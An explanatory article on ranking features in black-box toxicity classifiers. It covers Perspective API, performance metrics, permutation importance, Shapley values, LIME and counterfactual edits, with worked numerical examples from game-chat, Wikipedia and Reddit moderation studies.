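# Feature importance in black-box toxicity classifiers

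## What does a moderation classifier decide, and what does it mean to rank its features?

A toxicity classifier scores how likely a message is to be abusive, or to be followed by abuse. Social networks, online games and newspaper comment sections use these scores to help decide whether to leave a message alone or act on it, by removing it or by warning or punishing the sender. Feature-importance analysis ranks the properties of a message, or of the conversation around it, by how much they affect the score. These properties, called features, can be a particular word, the strength of the negative feeling in the text, a marker of politeness such as "please", or any of these at a particular point in the conversation. Researchers need special methods to rank them because most classifiers now in use are black boxes, meaning that the owner keeps the model hidden or that the model is open but too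 complicated for anyone to follow.

The meaning of a feature ranking depends on what the model was predicting and how the platform used the prediction. A single chat message can show both.

### From report to decision

Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2020), in *Using Sentiment Information for Preemptive Detection of Toxic Comments in Online Conversations*, studied 26,964 chat conversations from a popular video game. Each conversation has up to 50 messages, and most messages are about four words long. The last message in each conversation is one that a user reported. Community moderators took action on the message in 54% of cases and ignored the report in the other 46%, so a report alone was a poor predictor of whether a moderator would act.

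A moderation classifier gives a message a score, and a person or a rule uses that score to decide what happens to the message. Suppose a player reports another player's four-word message, and the classifier scores it 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the platform treats anything above 0.6 as probably toxic, the message goes to the top of a moderator's queue or, on a more automated platform, is removed before a moderator has read it. With a score of 0.55, the report might have lapsed. The platform chooses the threshold, and sets it lower if it would rather remove more harmless messages than leave more abuse up.

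A classifier's score and human judgement can differ widely. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) looked for discussions between Wikipedia editors that began politely and ended in personal attacks. To find candidates, they used Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. They counted a comment as civil if it scored below 0.4 and as toxic if it scored 0.6 or more, then asked three crowdworkers to read each conversation that seemed to turn toxic. All three saw a personal attack at the end of only 14% of these conversations. The gap arose partly because the crowdworkers were asked a stricter question (a comment can be rude without attacking anyone present) and partly because all three had to agree. Still, relying on the threshold alone would have produced a very different set of conversations.

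### Detection and preemptive prediction

Researchers use "toxicity prediction" for two different tasks. In detection, the model scores a message that has already been posted. In preemptive prediction, the model receives only the earlier messages and predicts whether a later one will be toxic. The Laval researchers Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury address detection in *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018), including cases where users disguise their wording to get past filters. Their 2020 paper is about preemptive prediction. The two papers are easy to confuse because their titles and many of their features are similar.

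Zhang and colleagues introduced the preemptive task of predicting whether a civil conversation will derail into personal attacks. Their model made this prediction from the first comment and the first reply, both of which were civil. They paired each conversation that derailed with one from the same Wikipedia talk page that stayed civil, which gave 1,270 pairs and meant that random guessing would be right half the time. People who tried the task were right 72% of the time.

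Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury applied the task to game chat and made it harder. Their model received the ten messages before a reported one and had to predict whether a moderator would act on the reported message, with no matched conversation for comparison. They treated the moderator's action as the sign that a chat had turned toxic, whereas the Wikipedia task relied on crowdworkers to recognise personal attacks. Since every conversation in the game data ends in a report, the "healthy" ones are those in which a moderator rejected the report, and some of them may still have been quite unpleasant.

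All this affects what a ranking can contain. A detection model has the insult in its input, so insults should rank near the top. Zhang and colleagues chose conversations with civil openings, which give a preemptive model little open hostility to detect and leave subtler features such as hedges ("I think", "it seems") and blunt questions. In the game chat, the model also lacked the reported message, which the moderator could read.

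### Two kinds of black box

Perspective API is the standard example of a model that outsiders can only query. A user submits a short text and gets back a score. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service, and listed what users could not learn from the score alone. Jigsaw, its developer, did not document who had labelled the training data, and it retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. It also ignored context, so an message got the same score whether it was sent to a friend or an enemy. A score of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of such messages are abusive, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections.

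Silent retraining is the worst of these problems for anyone who wants to rank features. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of texts for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. A ranking made before such a change may describe a model that no longer exists, and the analyst cannot tell whether it does.

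Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. Its reasons for closing the service include falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study its past behaviour. But many methods for probing a hidden model alter a message and score it again, which is impossible with stored scores alone.

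A model can also be a black box even when every one of its weights is open to inspection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) took RoBERTa, an openly available transformer language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for one job) on 20,000 comments from news websites. They could inspect all of its more than a hundred million weights, but no single weight stands for an insult or a pronoun. An analyst who wants to know why a comment scored high therefore still has to compare inputs with outputs, perhaps with some help from the model's internal calculations. The logistic regression that Zhang and colleagues used is simpler, since it multiplies each feature by one number and adds up the results. Anyone can read those numbers, though they can still be hard to interpret.

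### What platforms use in late 2026

Fine-tuned transformers are still common, but platforms are now adding, or switching to, large language models that take a written policy as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the difference. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, but it never receives the policy as input. The newer kind of model takes both the policy and the message and returns a conclusion with written reasoning, so a platform can change its rules without retraining the model. It is slower and costs more to run. OpenAI also reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform it, and that the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model examines. Conventional classifiers therefore often remain in use as a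 first filter.

The largest case is Meta, which announced in March that it would bring more advanced AI into content enforcement over the next few years and keep people for the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was handling half of the company's content review, and Meta planned to raise that to 90% by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta employees have complained that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans. In October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was still asking the public for evidence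 on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

### How good is the classifier?

A ranking of features is only as interesting as the predictions behind it, so the usual measures of performance come first. Dhara and Sheth tested their model on 4,000 comments, with these results:

| | Model output: toxic | Model output: not toxic |
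|---|---|---|
| **Label: toxic** | 196 | 120 |
| **Label: not toxic** | 118 | 3,566 |

Accuracy is the share of all comments that the model classified correctly: 196 plus 3,566, out of 4,000, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that were labeled toxic, 196 out of 314, or 0.62. Recall is the share of comments labeled toxic that the model flagged, 196 out of 316, or 0.62. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is low if either of them is low, and here it is also 0.62.

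The 94% accuracy looks much better than the rest because most of the comments are non-toxic. Of the 4,000 comments, 3,684 carry the non-toxic label, so a program that called every comment harmless would score 92%. The model improves on this majority baseline by about two percentage points.

On a live platform, abuse can be rarer still. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and found that 2.7% broke its rules, which cover nudity and self-harm as well as abuse. A classifier that flagged nothing would have been 97.3% accurate. Every post that Bluesky's own moderation system flagged in this sample broke the rules (precision 1.00), but the system caught only 12% of the offending posts, for an F1 score of 0.22. Google's Gemini 3.5 had the highest F1 score, 0.60, of the language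 models tested with Bluesky's written policy. It caught two thirds of the offending posts, but almost half of the posts it flagged were harmless.

In the game chat, moderators acted on 54% of messages, so always guessing "act" gives a baseline accuracy of 54%. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury's best model, a neural network that processes the ten messages in order, had an accuracy of 61.7%. Their logistic regression without sentiment features had 50.9%, which is below the baseline. Always guessing "act" also gives an F1 score of about 0.70 for the moderated messages, from a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 1, while the best model scored 0.691. The ten messages contain a faint signal, and any ranking of the features describes how the model divides that signal among them.

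### What a ranking ranks

A feature is one measurable property of the input. In the game-chat study, each message has 26 features, including whether it contains a greeting, whether it uses "you", and how negative its most negative word is. Ten messages have 260 features, because "you" in the last message before the report counts separately from "you" nine messages earlier. A fine-tuned transformer has no such hand-made list, and its features are usually the words of the message or pieces of those words.

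Global importance is how much a feature matters to a model over a whole dataset. Local attribution is how much each part of one message contributed to that message's score. The two can easily differ. A rare slur may account for nearly all of the score of the one message that contains it but have little effect across 26,964 conversations, while "you" may matter a little almost everywhere without dominating any message's score. Several methods can compute each, and they do not always produce the same ranking.

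Suppose a ranking for the game chat puts "you" near the top. An engineer who maintains the classifier will take this to mean that the model uses the word, so changing the pronouns will change the scores. A researcher who studies online conflict wants to know what in the data predicts the outcome, regardless of the model fitted, such as whether chats full of "you" more often end with a moderator stepping in. The player who lost a message and the moderator who has to answer the appeal want to know why that message deserved action, including which rule it broke and what in those four words broke it.

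## How are a classifier's features ranked?

A global ranking starts from a table in which each row is a message or a conversation. Each column is a feature except the last, which holds the label that a moderator or crowdworker chose. In the game-chat study, the table has 26,964 rows and 260 feature columns. To rank the features, an analyst reduces each feature column to a single number, and there are five common ways to do this. They measure different things, so they can rank the same classifier's features differently even when applied correctly.

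### Reading the coefficients

Logistic regression is the easy case, because the model already contains one number per feature. It computes the probability p that a message is toxic from a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the feature values, and the b's are the coefficients learned in training. The left-hand side is the log-odds of "toxic". If one feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, the log-odds rise by that feature's coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.8 multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Ranking features by the size of their coefficients takes no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's weights and is no use for a transformer.

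"One unit" can mean different things for different features. For example, a hypothetical classifier might have two features, the strength of the message's most negative word, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the message contains "you".

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Coefficient × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-word strength | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Contains "you" (yes/no) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

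Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives the effect of a typical difference between messages. The pronoun ranks first by this measure. The negative word has a much larger raw coefficient, but that coefficient measures the effect of going from the mildest possible message to the harshest, and most messages are much closer together in negative-word strength, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

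Both orders are valid, because the raw coefficient describes the model alone, while the standardised one describes the model together with a particular set of messages. If only one message in ten contained "you", the feature's standard deviation would drop to 0.3 and its standardised coefficient to 0.24, returning it to second place even though the classifier had not changed. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, proposed dividing numeric features by two standard deviations and leaving yes/no features alone. The coefficients are then 0.60 for the numeric feature and 0.8 for the pronoun, so the pronoun ranks first however rare it is. A coefficient ranking is hard to interpret unless its author states the scaling.

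Even after rescaling, coefficients can be unreliable when features are correlated. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, works through a model of the wages of 534 people surveyed in 1985. Wages rise with age in the raw data, yet age has a negative coefficient, because a coefficient describes how wages vary with one feature when all the others, including work experience, are held fixed. Age and experience rise together, so their coefficients are hard to estimate separately. When the developers refitted the model on different portions of the data, the two coefficients varied widely, and one was positive whenever the other was negative. The coefficient for experience became more stable once they removed age.

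CARES Blog's *Recovering Effect Sizes from Dichotomous Variables Using Logistic Regression* shows in a simulation that a logistic regression coefficient shrinks when the analyst leaves out another strong predictor. This happens even in randomised experiments. The coefficient for "you" is therefore not comparable between a model with sentiment features and one without them.

### Shuffling a column

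Permutation importance works on any classifier. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the usual recipe. Score the trained model on a dataset, by accuracy or some other measure, and call the result s. Shuffle one column, so that each message receives some other message's value for that feature, and score the model again. Repeat the shuffle K times and take the average loss:

importance of feature j = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

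The model does not change during the test. The test is better run on held-out data, since a feature can look important on the training data only because the model has overfitted to it.

The method needs only queries to the classifier, but shuffling each of 260 features ten times on 2,000 test conversations takes 5.2 million predictions. A logistic regression can make these quickly, but they would be expensive on a paid service. The analyst also has to be able to set the feature values. A service such as Perspective accepts only text, so swapping the politeness of two messages would require rewriting both.

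The results don't add up to a fixed total, though they are easy to misread as shares of one. Shuffling can make a model predict worse than always guessing the average would, so the importances can add up to more than the model's original score. In scikit-learn's own example, a model of diabetes progression has an R² of 0.356 (the share of the variation it accounts for), while the importances of its top four features add up to 0.524.

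Importance scores also depend on the performance measure, especially when toxic messages are rare. If shuffling a feature left Dhara and Sheth's news-comment classifier unable to flag anything, its accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, but its F1 score would fall from 0.62 to zero. Rankings from a weak model are also less reliable, because a feature that matters little to a bad model could matter a lot to a good one, according to scikit-learn's documentation. This caution applies to the game-chat models, since the best of them improved little on its baseline.

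Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead of a difference. Their "model reliance" is the model's average error with the feature scrambled, divided by its ordinary average error. A value of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the error, and 2 means that it doubles it. So that the result doesn't depend on a single random shuffle, they pair every row's value with every other row. This would take about 727 million predictions per feature for the game-chat table, so they also offer a version in which the two halves of the data swap values, which takes 26,964.

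### Leaving a column out

Ablation removes the feature entirely. The analyst trains one model on all the features and another on all but one, then compares their performance. Ranking 260 features this way requires 260 extra rounds of training. This is feasible on a laptop for logistic regression, but takes far more compute for a fine-tuned transformer. It is impossible for someone else's hidden model, because the analyst has neither the training data nor the training procedure.

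Ablation compares a model trained with a feature to one retrained without it. As Fisher and colleagues point out, this does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance" because the two models share a training algorithm. Ablation is the right method for deciding whether a feature is worth collecting, but a poor one for explaining a decision by the classifier now in service, which may rely heavily on a feature that a retrained model could do without.

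### Counting the splits in a forest

Random forests and other tree ensembles produce a feature ranking as a by-product of training. A decision tree splits messages into groups by testing one feature at a time, using the splits that leave the groups purer. A standard measure of impurity, called Gini impurity, is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the toxic share of the group. It is zero when the messages are all toxic or all non-toxic, and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed.

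Suppose a tree splits 100 messages, 50 of them toxic, by whether they contain the word "you". The impurity before the split is 0.5. Of the 60 messages with the word, 40 are toxic, for an impurity of 0.44. Of the 40 without it, 10 are toxic, for an impurity of 0.375. The weighted average is 0.417, so the split reduces impurity by 0.083. A feature's impurity importance is the sum of these reductions over every split that uses it, across all trees, with more weight for splits that more messages reach.

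This measure takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals and reflects the training data, including any overfitting. According to scikit-learn, it also favours features with many possible values. A tree can split a sentiment score with 200 distinct values at 199 points, and one of those splits may look good by chance, while "contains you" allows only one split. In a toxicity classifier, the bias therefore inflates the importance of sentiment scores relative to individual words. According to the scikit-learn page, permutation importance has no such bias. However, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) cites earlier research that did find it in the permutation measure for random forests, so changing methods may not remove the problem entirely.

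### Averaging Shapley values

A feature's Shapley value for one message is its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the features could be added. The next section has a worked example using the words of a message. To rank the features globally, the analyst ignores the sign of each feature's values and averages them over all the messages.

In principle this needs only queries, but the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. With 26 features there are about 67 million subsets, and with 260 there are around 10⁷⁸. Software therefore samples the subsets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Even so, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider the popular SHAP version too computationally demanding for large problems.

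In a linear model with unrelated features, each Shapley value, measured in log-odds, is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the message's value and the average value. In the invented classifier, the average size of these Shapley values is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for "you" and about 2.0 × 0.12 = 0.24 for negative-word strength, if that feature's values follow a bell curve. Standardised coefficients rank the two features in the same order.

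Averaged Shapley values measure how far a feature moves the score, whether or not that makes the score more accurate. If a classifier raises the score of every message with an exclamation mark, on a platform where exclamation marks have nothing to do with abuse, the feature's average Shapley value is large. Its permutation importance is still about zero, because shuffling replaces one irrelevant value with another. Somebody looking for the classifier's bad habits would therefore find this one in the Shapley ranking but not in the permutation ranking.

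| Method | What the analyst needs | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression coefficients | The model's weights | None | Differing scales; unstable when features overlap |
| Permutation importance | Queries, with control of the feature values | Features × shuffles × test examples | Unrealistic inputs when features overlap |
| Ablation by retraining | Training data and procedure | One training run per feature | A feature with a substitute scores zero |
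| Impurity importance | The inside of a tree ensemble | Almost none | Favours features with many values; reflects overfitting |
| Averaged absolute Shapley values | Queries, with control of the feature values | Very high without shortcuts | Unrealistic inputs when features overlap |

### What overlap does to a ranking

Text features often overlap. For example, a message that contains an insult usually also has a very negative score for its most negative word and a low overall sentiment score.

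Suppose a classifier has two identical features, A and B, and an unrelated feature C, all with a standard deviation of 1. Analysts often fit linear models with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by adding the sum of their squares to the error that training minimises. If the best fit has a total weight of 1.2 on A and B, the predictions are the same however that weight is divided. The penalty is 1.2² = 1.44 if A gets all of it, but 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if A and B share it equally, so ridge regression gives them 0.6 each. If C has a weight of 0.8, it ranks first, although A and B together carry a stronger signal.

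Ablation can even give both A and B, which carry the same signal, an importance of about zero. If the analyst drops A, the retrained model moves the weight to B and predicts practically as well as before, and the same happens in reverse if the analyst drops B. An analyst who therefore deletes both loses the strongest signal in the data. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library, warns of the same problem with permutation importance when an analyst discards every feature below some threshold.

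Permutation importance falls in between. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model judged by squared error, it is proportional to the square of the coefficient. Here it is twice the square, which gives C a score of 1.28 and A and B 0.72 each. If A alone carried the full weight of 1.2, its score would be 2.88, so splitting the signal between two columns cuts each column's score to a quarter of that.

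### Why shuffling creates impossible messages

In that example the overlap made features look too unimportant, but it can also make them look too important. Hooker and Mentch explain why with a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling only the pregnancy column marks some men as pregnant. Similarly, shuffling "contains an insult" in a table of chat messages marks some messages as containing an insult although their most negative word is "meh". The classifier had no such rows in its training data, so its outputs for them are extrapolations, and permutation importance counts them like any other output.

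In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features, with coefficients they chose. Features 1 to 5 all have a coefficient of 1, feature 6 has 0, and features 7 to 10 have 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With unrelated features and 2,000 observations, linear models, random forests and neural networks all recovered the right order. Hooker and Mentch then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear model kept the correct order.

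When two features rise and fall together, the data lies along a diagonal and leaves two corners of the plot empty. Shuffling one feature moves many of the test points into those corners. There, each tree in a forest bases its prediction on a group of real observations that may be far away, and which group it uses depends on how the tree happened to split. The prediction jumps, which raises the shuffled feature's importance score. In a smaller simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features, but the forest's predictions in the empty corners still varied with the other. Neural networks failed in a different way. A hundred networks trained on similar data disagreed more as the test points moved farther from the observations.

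Correlation between features can lower their importance scores, because the features substitute for each other, or raise them, because of extrapolation. The scikit-learn documentation states that correlated features score too low. In its example, a random forest trained on breast cancer data appears to have no important features, because each one has substitutes. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the data, so an analyst who knows that two features overlap still does not know whether their scores are too high or too low.

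Shapley values have the same problem, because their calculation also combines feature values that never occur together. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example from the Boston Housing data, a standard benchmark with 506 entries. For house number 63, worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), a linear regression with interaction terms predicted 6.0, but the Shapley value for the property-tax feature was 448. The calculation included combinations of feature values for which the model predicted a price of about −1,000.

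### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids unrealistic rows by replacing a feature's value with one that is plausible given the rest of the row. A man's row is never marked pregnant, and a message with an insult keeps a fairly negative value for "most negative word". A common way to do this is to predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. This requires a second model, of the features themselves. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the journal version of the argument, makes this point in its subtitle: "there is no free variable importance".

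Borgonovo and colleagues found that shuffled errors can still land outside the range of the real data, and proposed converting every feature to a bell-curve scale before shuffling. On the Boston data, ordinary permutation gave a zoning feature an importance of about 220, the highest in the model. Shuffling after the conversion cut it to 0.72, while their other new method, which generates artificial copies of the features, cut it only to 54. These results are too far apart to treat either as the true importance. The guarantee behind both methods also assumes that the dependence between features follows a Gaussian copula, which is unlikely for a table full of yes/no word features.

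In the Boston case, the regression was affected most and the random forest barely. This also qualifies the diagnosis of Hooker and Mentch, who blamed flexible models and found plain linear ones safe. The regression probably did worse because its interaction terms multiply pairs of features, and these products can become very large when a pair takes values that never occur together in the data.

Even when it works perfectly, conditional permutation measures only the information in a feature that the other features lack. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct values for Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Feature 1's importance falls from 0.167 with no correlation to 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9, which is below the 0.044 of feature 7, a feature with half its coefficient. Ablation has the same property, and Hooker and Mentch found that conditional permutation, ablation and retraining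 on shuffled data all produced the same order. This agreement suggests that the calculations are sound, but it also means that all three methods would rank a toxicity classifier's insult feature low if a sentiment score carried most of the same information.

### Ranking features in groups

The other solution is to shuffle or remove overlapping features as a group. In the ridge example, shuffling A and B together, so that they stay identical, gives the pair the full 2.88, well ahead of C. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the two correlated features together have an importance of about 0.63 (twice the variance of their sum), more than any other feature, which nobody could work out from their separate scores of 0.033. The drawbacks are that a group score doesn't show which member matters, and that somebody has to decide on the groups.

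*Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a large scale. Despite its title, the paper studied how people react to a ban, not which messages moderators remove. In June 2020 Reddit shut down around 2,000 communities, an event known as the Great Ban, and the researchers followed 16,828 users who had been active in 15 of them. From each user's earlier comments, they tried to predict changes in three things after the ban: how much the user posted, how toxic the comments were, and how many different communities the user took part in. Each change had five levels, from a large decrease to a large increase, and the model estimated what share of a group of users fell into each level.

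The study used 753 features in 69 blocks. The largest block, with 384 features, is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of a text. The individual numbers can't be interpreted, so it only makes sense to score them as a group. Other blocks cover punctuation, readability, personality traits or emoji use. The 69 blocks can be combined in about 6 × 10²⁰ ways, far too many to try, so the researchers used a greedy search, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the error falls. The search began with the best of ten starting sets, which were nine broad families of blocks and the full set. It then went through the blocks from weakest to strongest, testing whether to remove each block already in the set or add each one that wasn't. After three rounds it tested only removals, and it stopped when no removal reduced the error.

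| Predicted change | Blocks kept (of 69) | Fall in error compared with all features | Most important block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 22 | 17.2% | Earlier trends in activity and toxicity |
| Toxicity | 10 | 24.5% | Toxicity of earlier comments |
| Diversity of communities | 25 | 20.0% | None stood out |

Tessa and colleagues ranked the surviving blocks by how much the error rose without each one. For activity, removing the trends block raised the error by 19.8%, more than the increases for all the other blocks added together. For toxicity, removing the block of general toxicity scores raised it by 11.4%, compared with a total of 13.7% for the other blocks. Four blocks survived in all three tasks: trends, toxicity, punctuation, and mentions and links. A third of the blocks survived in none of them.

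A block's performance on its own can also be a poor guide to whether the search selects it. The winning trends block was only sixteenth best at predicting activity by itself, and mentions and links was among the seven worst. In the toxicity task, a block of insult scores did slightly better alone than the winning general toxicity block. These two blocks overlap heavily because both come from the same classifier, Detoxify. A greedy search can easily keep one of two similar blocks and discard the other, so a block's absence from the final list is weak evidence that its content is irrelevant.

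The toxicity features may predict well partly because of how the outcome is defined. The researchers defined the change as toxicity after the ban minus toxicity before it, divided by toxicity before it, so earlier toxicity is part of the quantity the model predicts. Users who were unusually toxic before the ban would also tend to drift back towards their normal level with or without one. The researchers describe their findings as correlations. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (Tessa, Cima and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, uses a cleaner outcome, which is whether a user left Reddit after the ban. Features of past activity were the most informative for that outcome, followed by users' relations with others and by toxicity, while writing style added little.

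## How is the score of a single message traced to its words?

Local attribution divides the score of a single message among its words. A moderator answering an appeal needs this because a ranking computed over thousands of conversations does little to explain the score of one message. Most methods alter the message and score it again, so they work on any classifier that accepts queries. LIME and SHAP are the two most widely adopted methods, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026).

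Suppose a player types "pretty useless" in a game chat, and a classifier gives these invented scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.05 |
| pretty | 0.05 |
| useless | 0.45 |
| pretty useless | 0.60 |

The message scores 0.55 more than empty text, and the question is how much of that rise belongs to each word.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method is to delete a word, score the message again and call the drop that word's importance. If a message scores 0.60, and deleting "pretty" lowers the score to 0.45 while deleting "useless" lowers it to 0.05, then "pretty" has an importance of 0.15 and "useless" 0.55. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used this method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* to study neural networks that classify film reviews. A message of n words takes n + 1 queries, the fewest of any method that uses only the classifier's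 output.

But 0.15 and 0.55 add up to 0.70, and the score rose by only 0.55. The gap comes from an interaction between the words. "Pretty" adds nothing on its own, but it intensifies "useless" and adds 0.15 to its effect. Deleting either word removes this extra 0.15, so the method counts it twice.

When words can stand in for each other, deletion underestimates their importance, just as ablation does with overlapping features. Suppose "stupid" and "idiot" each score 0.90 alone and 0.95 together. Deleting either one lowers the score by only 0.05, so a message that is almost certainly toxic seems to contain no important word. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, saw this effect in a test on product reviews. They trained decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. Removing one word at a time recovered far fewer of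 those words than their own method did, because changing a single word often left the tree's output unchanged.

### LIME

Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), deletes several words at once:

1. Pick at random how many words to delete, and which ones. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. Score every shortened text with the classifier.
3. Weight each text by its similarity to the original message. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ is a width that the analyst sets.
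4. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present, using no more than a chosen number of words. Its coefficients are the explanation.

"Pretty useless" has only four versions. If the full message has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.12 for "pretty" and 0.52 for "useless". The fitted model gives the full message 0.59, close to the classifier's score, but it gives the empty text an impossible score of −0.05. Some error is unavoidable because a linear model cannot represent an interaction between the words, and the weighting makes most of that error fall on the texts least like the original.

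In the decision-tree test, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that the trees used. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even for texts close to the message. An analyst can check this by measuring how well the linear model fits the scores of the shortened texts. A LIME explanation published without that figure is hard to judge.

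### Shapley values for words

The words of "pretty useless" can be added in two orders, and each word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two. If "pretty" comes first, it adds nothing, and "useless" then adds 0.55. If "useless" comes first, it adds 0.40, and "pretty" then adds 0.15. The averages are 0.075 for "pretty" and 0.475 for "useless", which sum to 0.55. Each word receives half of the interaction. In the other example, "stupid" and "idiot" get 0.45 each, which is much more sensible than 0.05.

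For a message of n words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in it, and v is the classifier's score for a text that keeps only those words. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. It showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the difference between the message's score and the starting score, they give absent words zero, and they are consistent. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, the word's attribution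 cannot go down. These are good reasons to prefer Shapley values, but splitting the interaction evenly is still a convention. Someone who thinks an intensifier deserves all the credit for intensifying would give "pretty" the full 0.15, and the attributions would still add up to the right total.

The number of queries is again the main difficulty, since a twenty-word comment has more than a million versions. One shortcut is to sample some of the orders. A hundred random orders of twenty words take about 1,900 queries and give an estimate that varies a little from run to run.

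The other shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. A text that keeps k of the n words gets a weight of (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words. In a four-word message, this is 0.25 for each text with one or three words and 0.125 for each text with two. The weights for the empty text and the full message are infinite, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. LIME's weights instead shrink steadily as more words are removed. Lundberg and Lee proved that their weights recover the Shapley values and that LIME's generally do not. The regression also makes better use of its queries. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), it was much more accurate than sampled orders on two non-linear test models.

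### The smallest edit that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a message that would have produced a different decision. A player who wants to know why a message disappeared may find this more useful than each word's share of the score. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for this change as an optimisation problem: among all texts that the classifier labels differently from the original, find the one closest to it.

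Searching all texts is impossible, so in practice programs use shortcuts. Li and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning to find the fewest words whose removal changes the label. Bhan and colleagues first use a local attribution method to find the words that contribute most to the toxicity score, then have a language model suggest replacements. In one of their examples, the program changes a swear word to "hell" and "you" to "they". The classifier no longer labels the text toxic, but the new pronoun also changes whom the text is about.

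Newer methods have a large language model edit the message. *FitCF* (2025) gives the model the top-ranked words and tells it to change the label with minimal edits. Models don't always keep their edits minimal. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model asked to make a minimal edit to a negative film review kept little besides "The movie was". When the language model is itself the classifier, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends scoring the edited text in a new session, because the earlier verdict could influence the new one. Its subtitle calls such self-generated explanations unreliable.

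Unlike a word's Shapley value, the effect of deleting it on the moderation decision depends on the platform's threshold. If the platform removes anything above 0.5, deleting "useless" keeps the message up. Deleting "pretty" does too, because it lowers the score to 0.45, even though the word's Shapley value is just 0.075. If the threshold is 0.4, only deleting "useless" keeps the message up.

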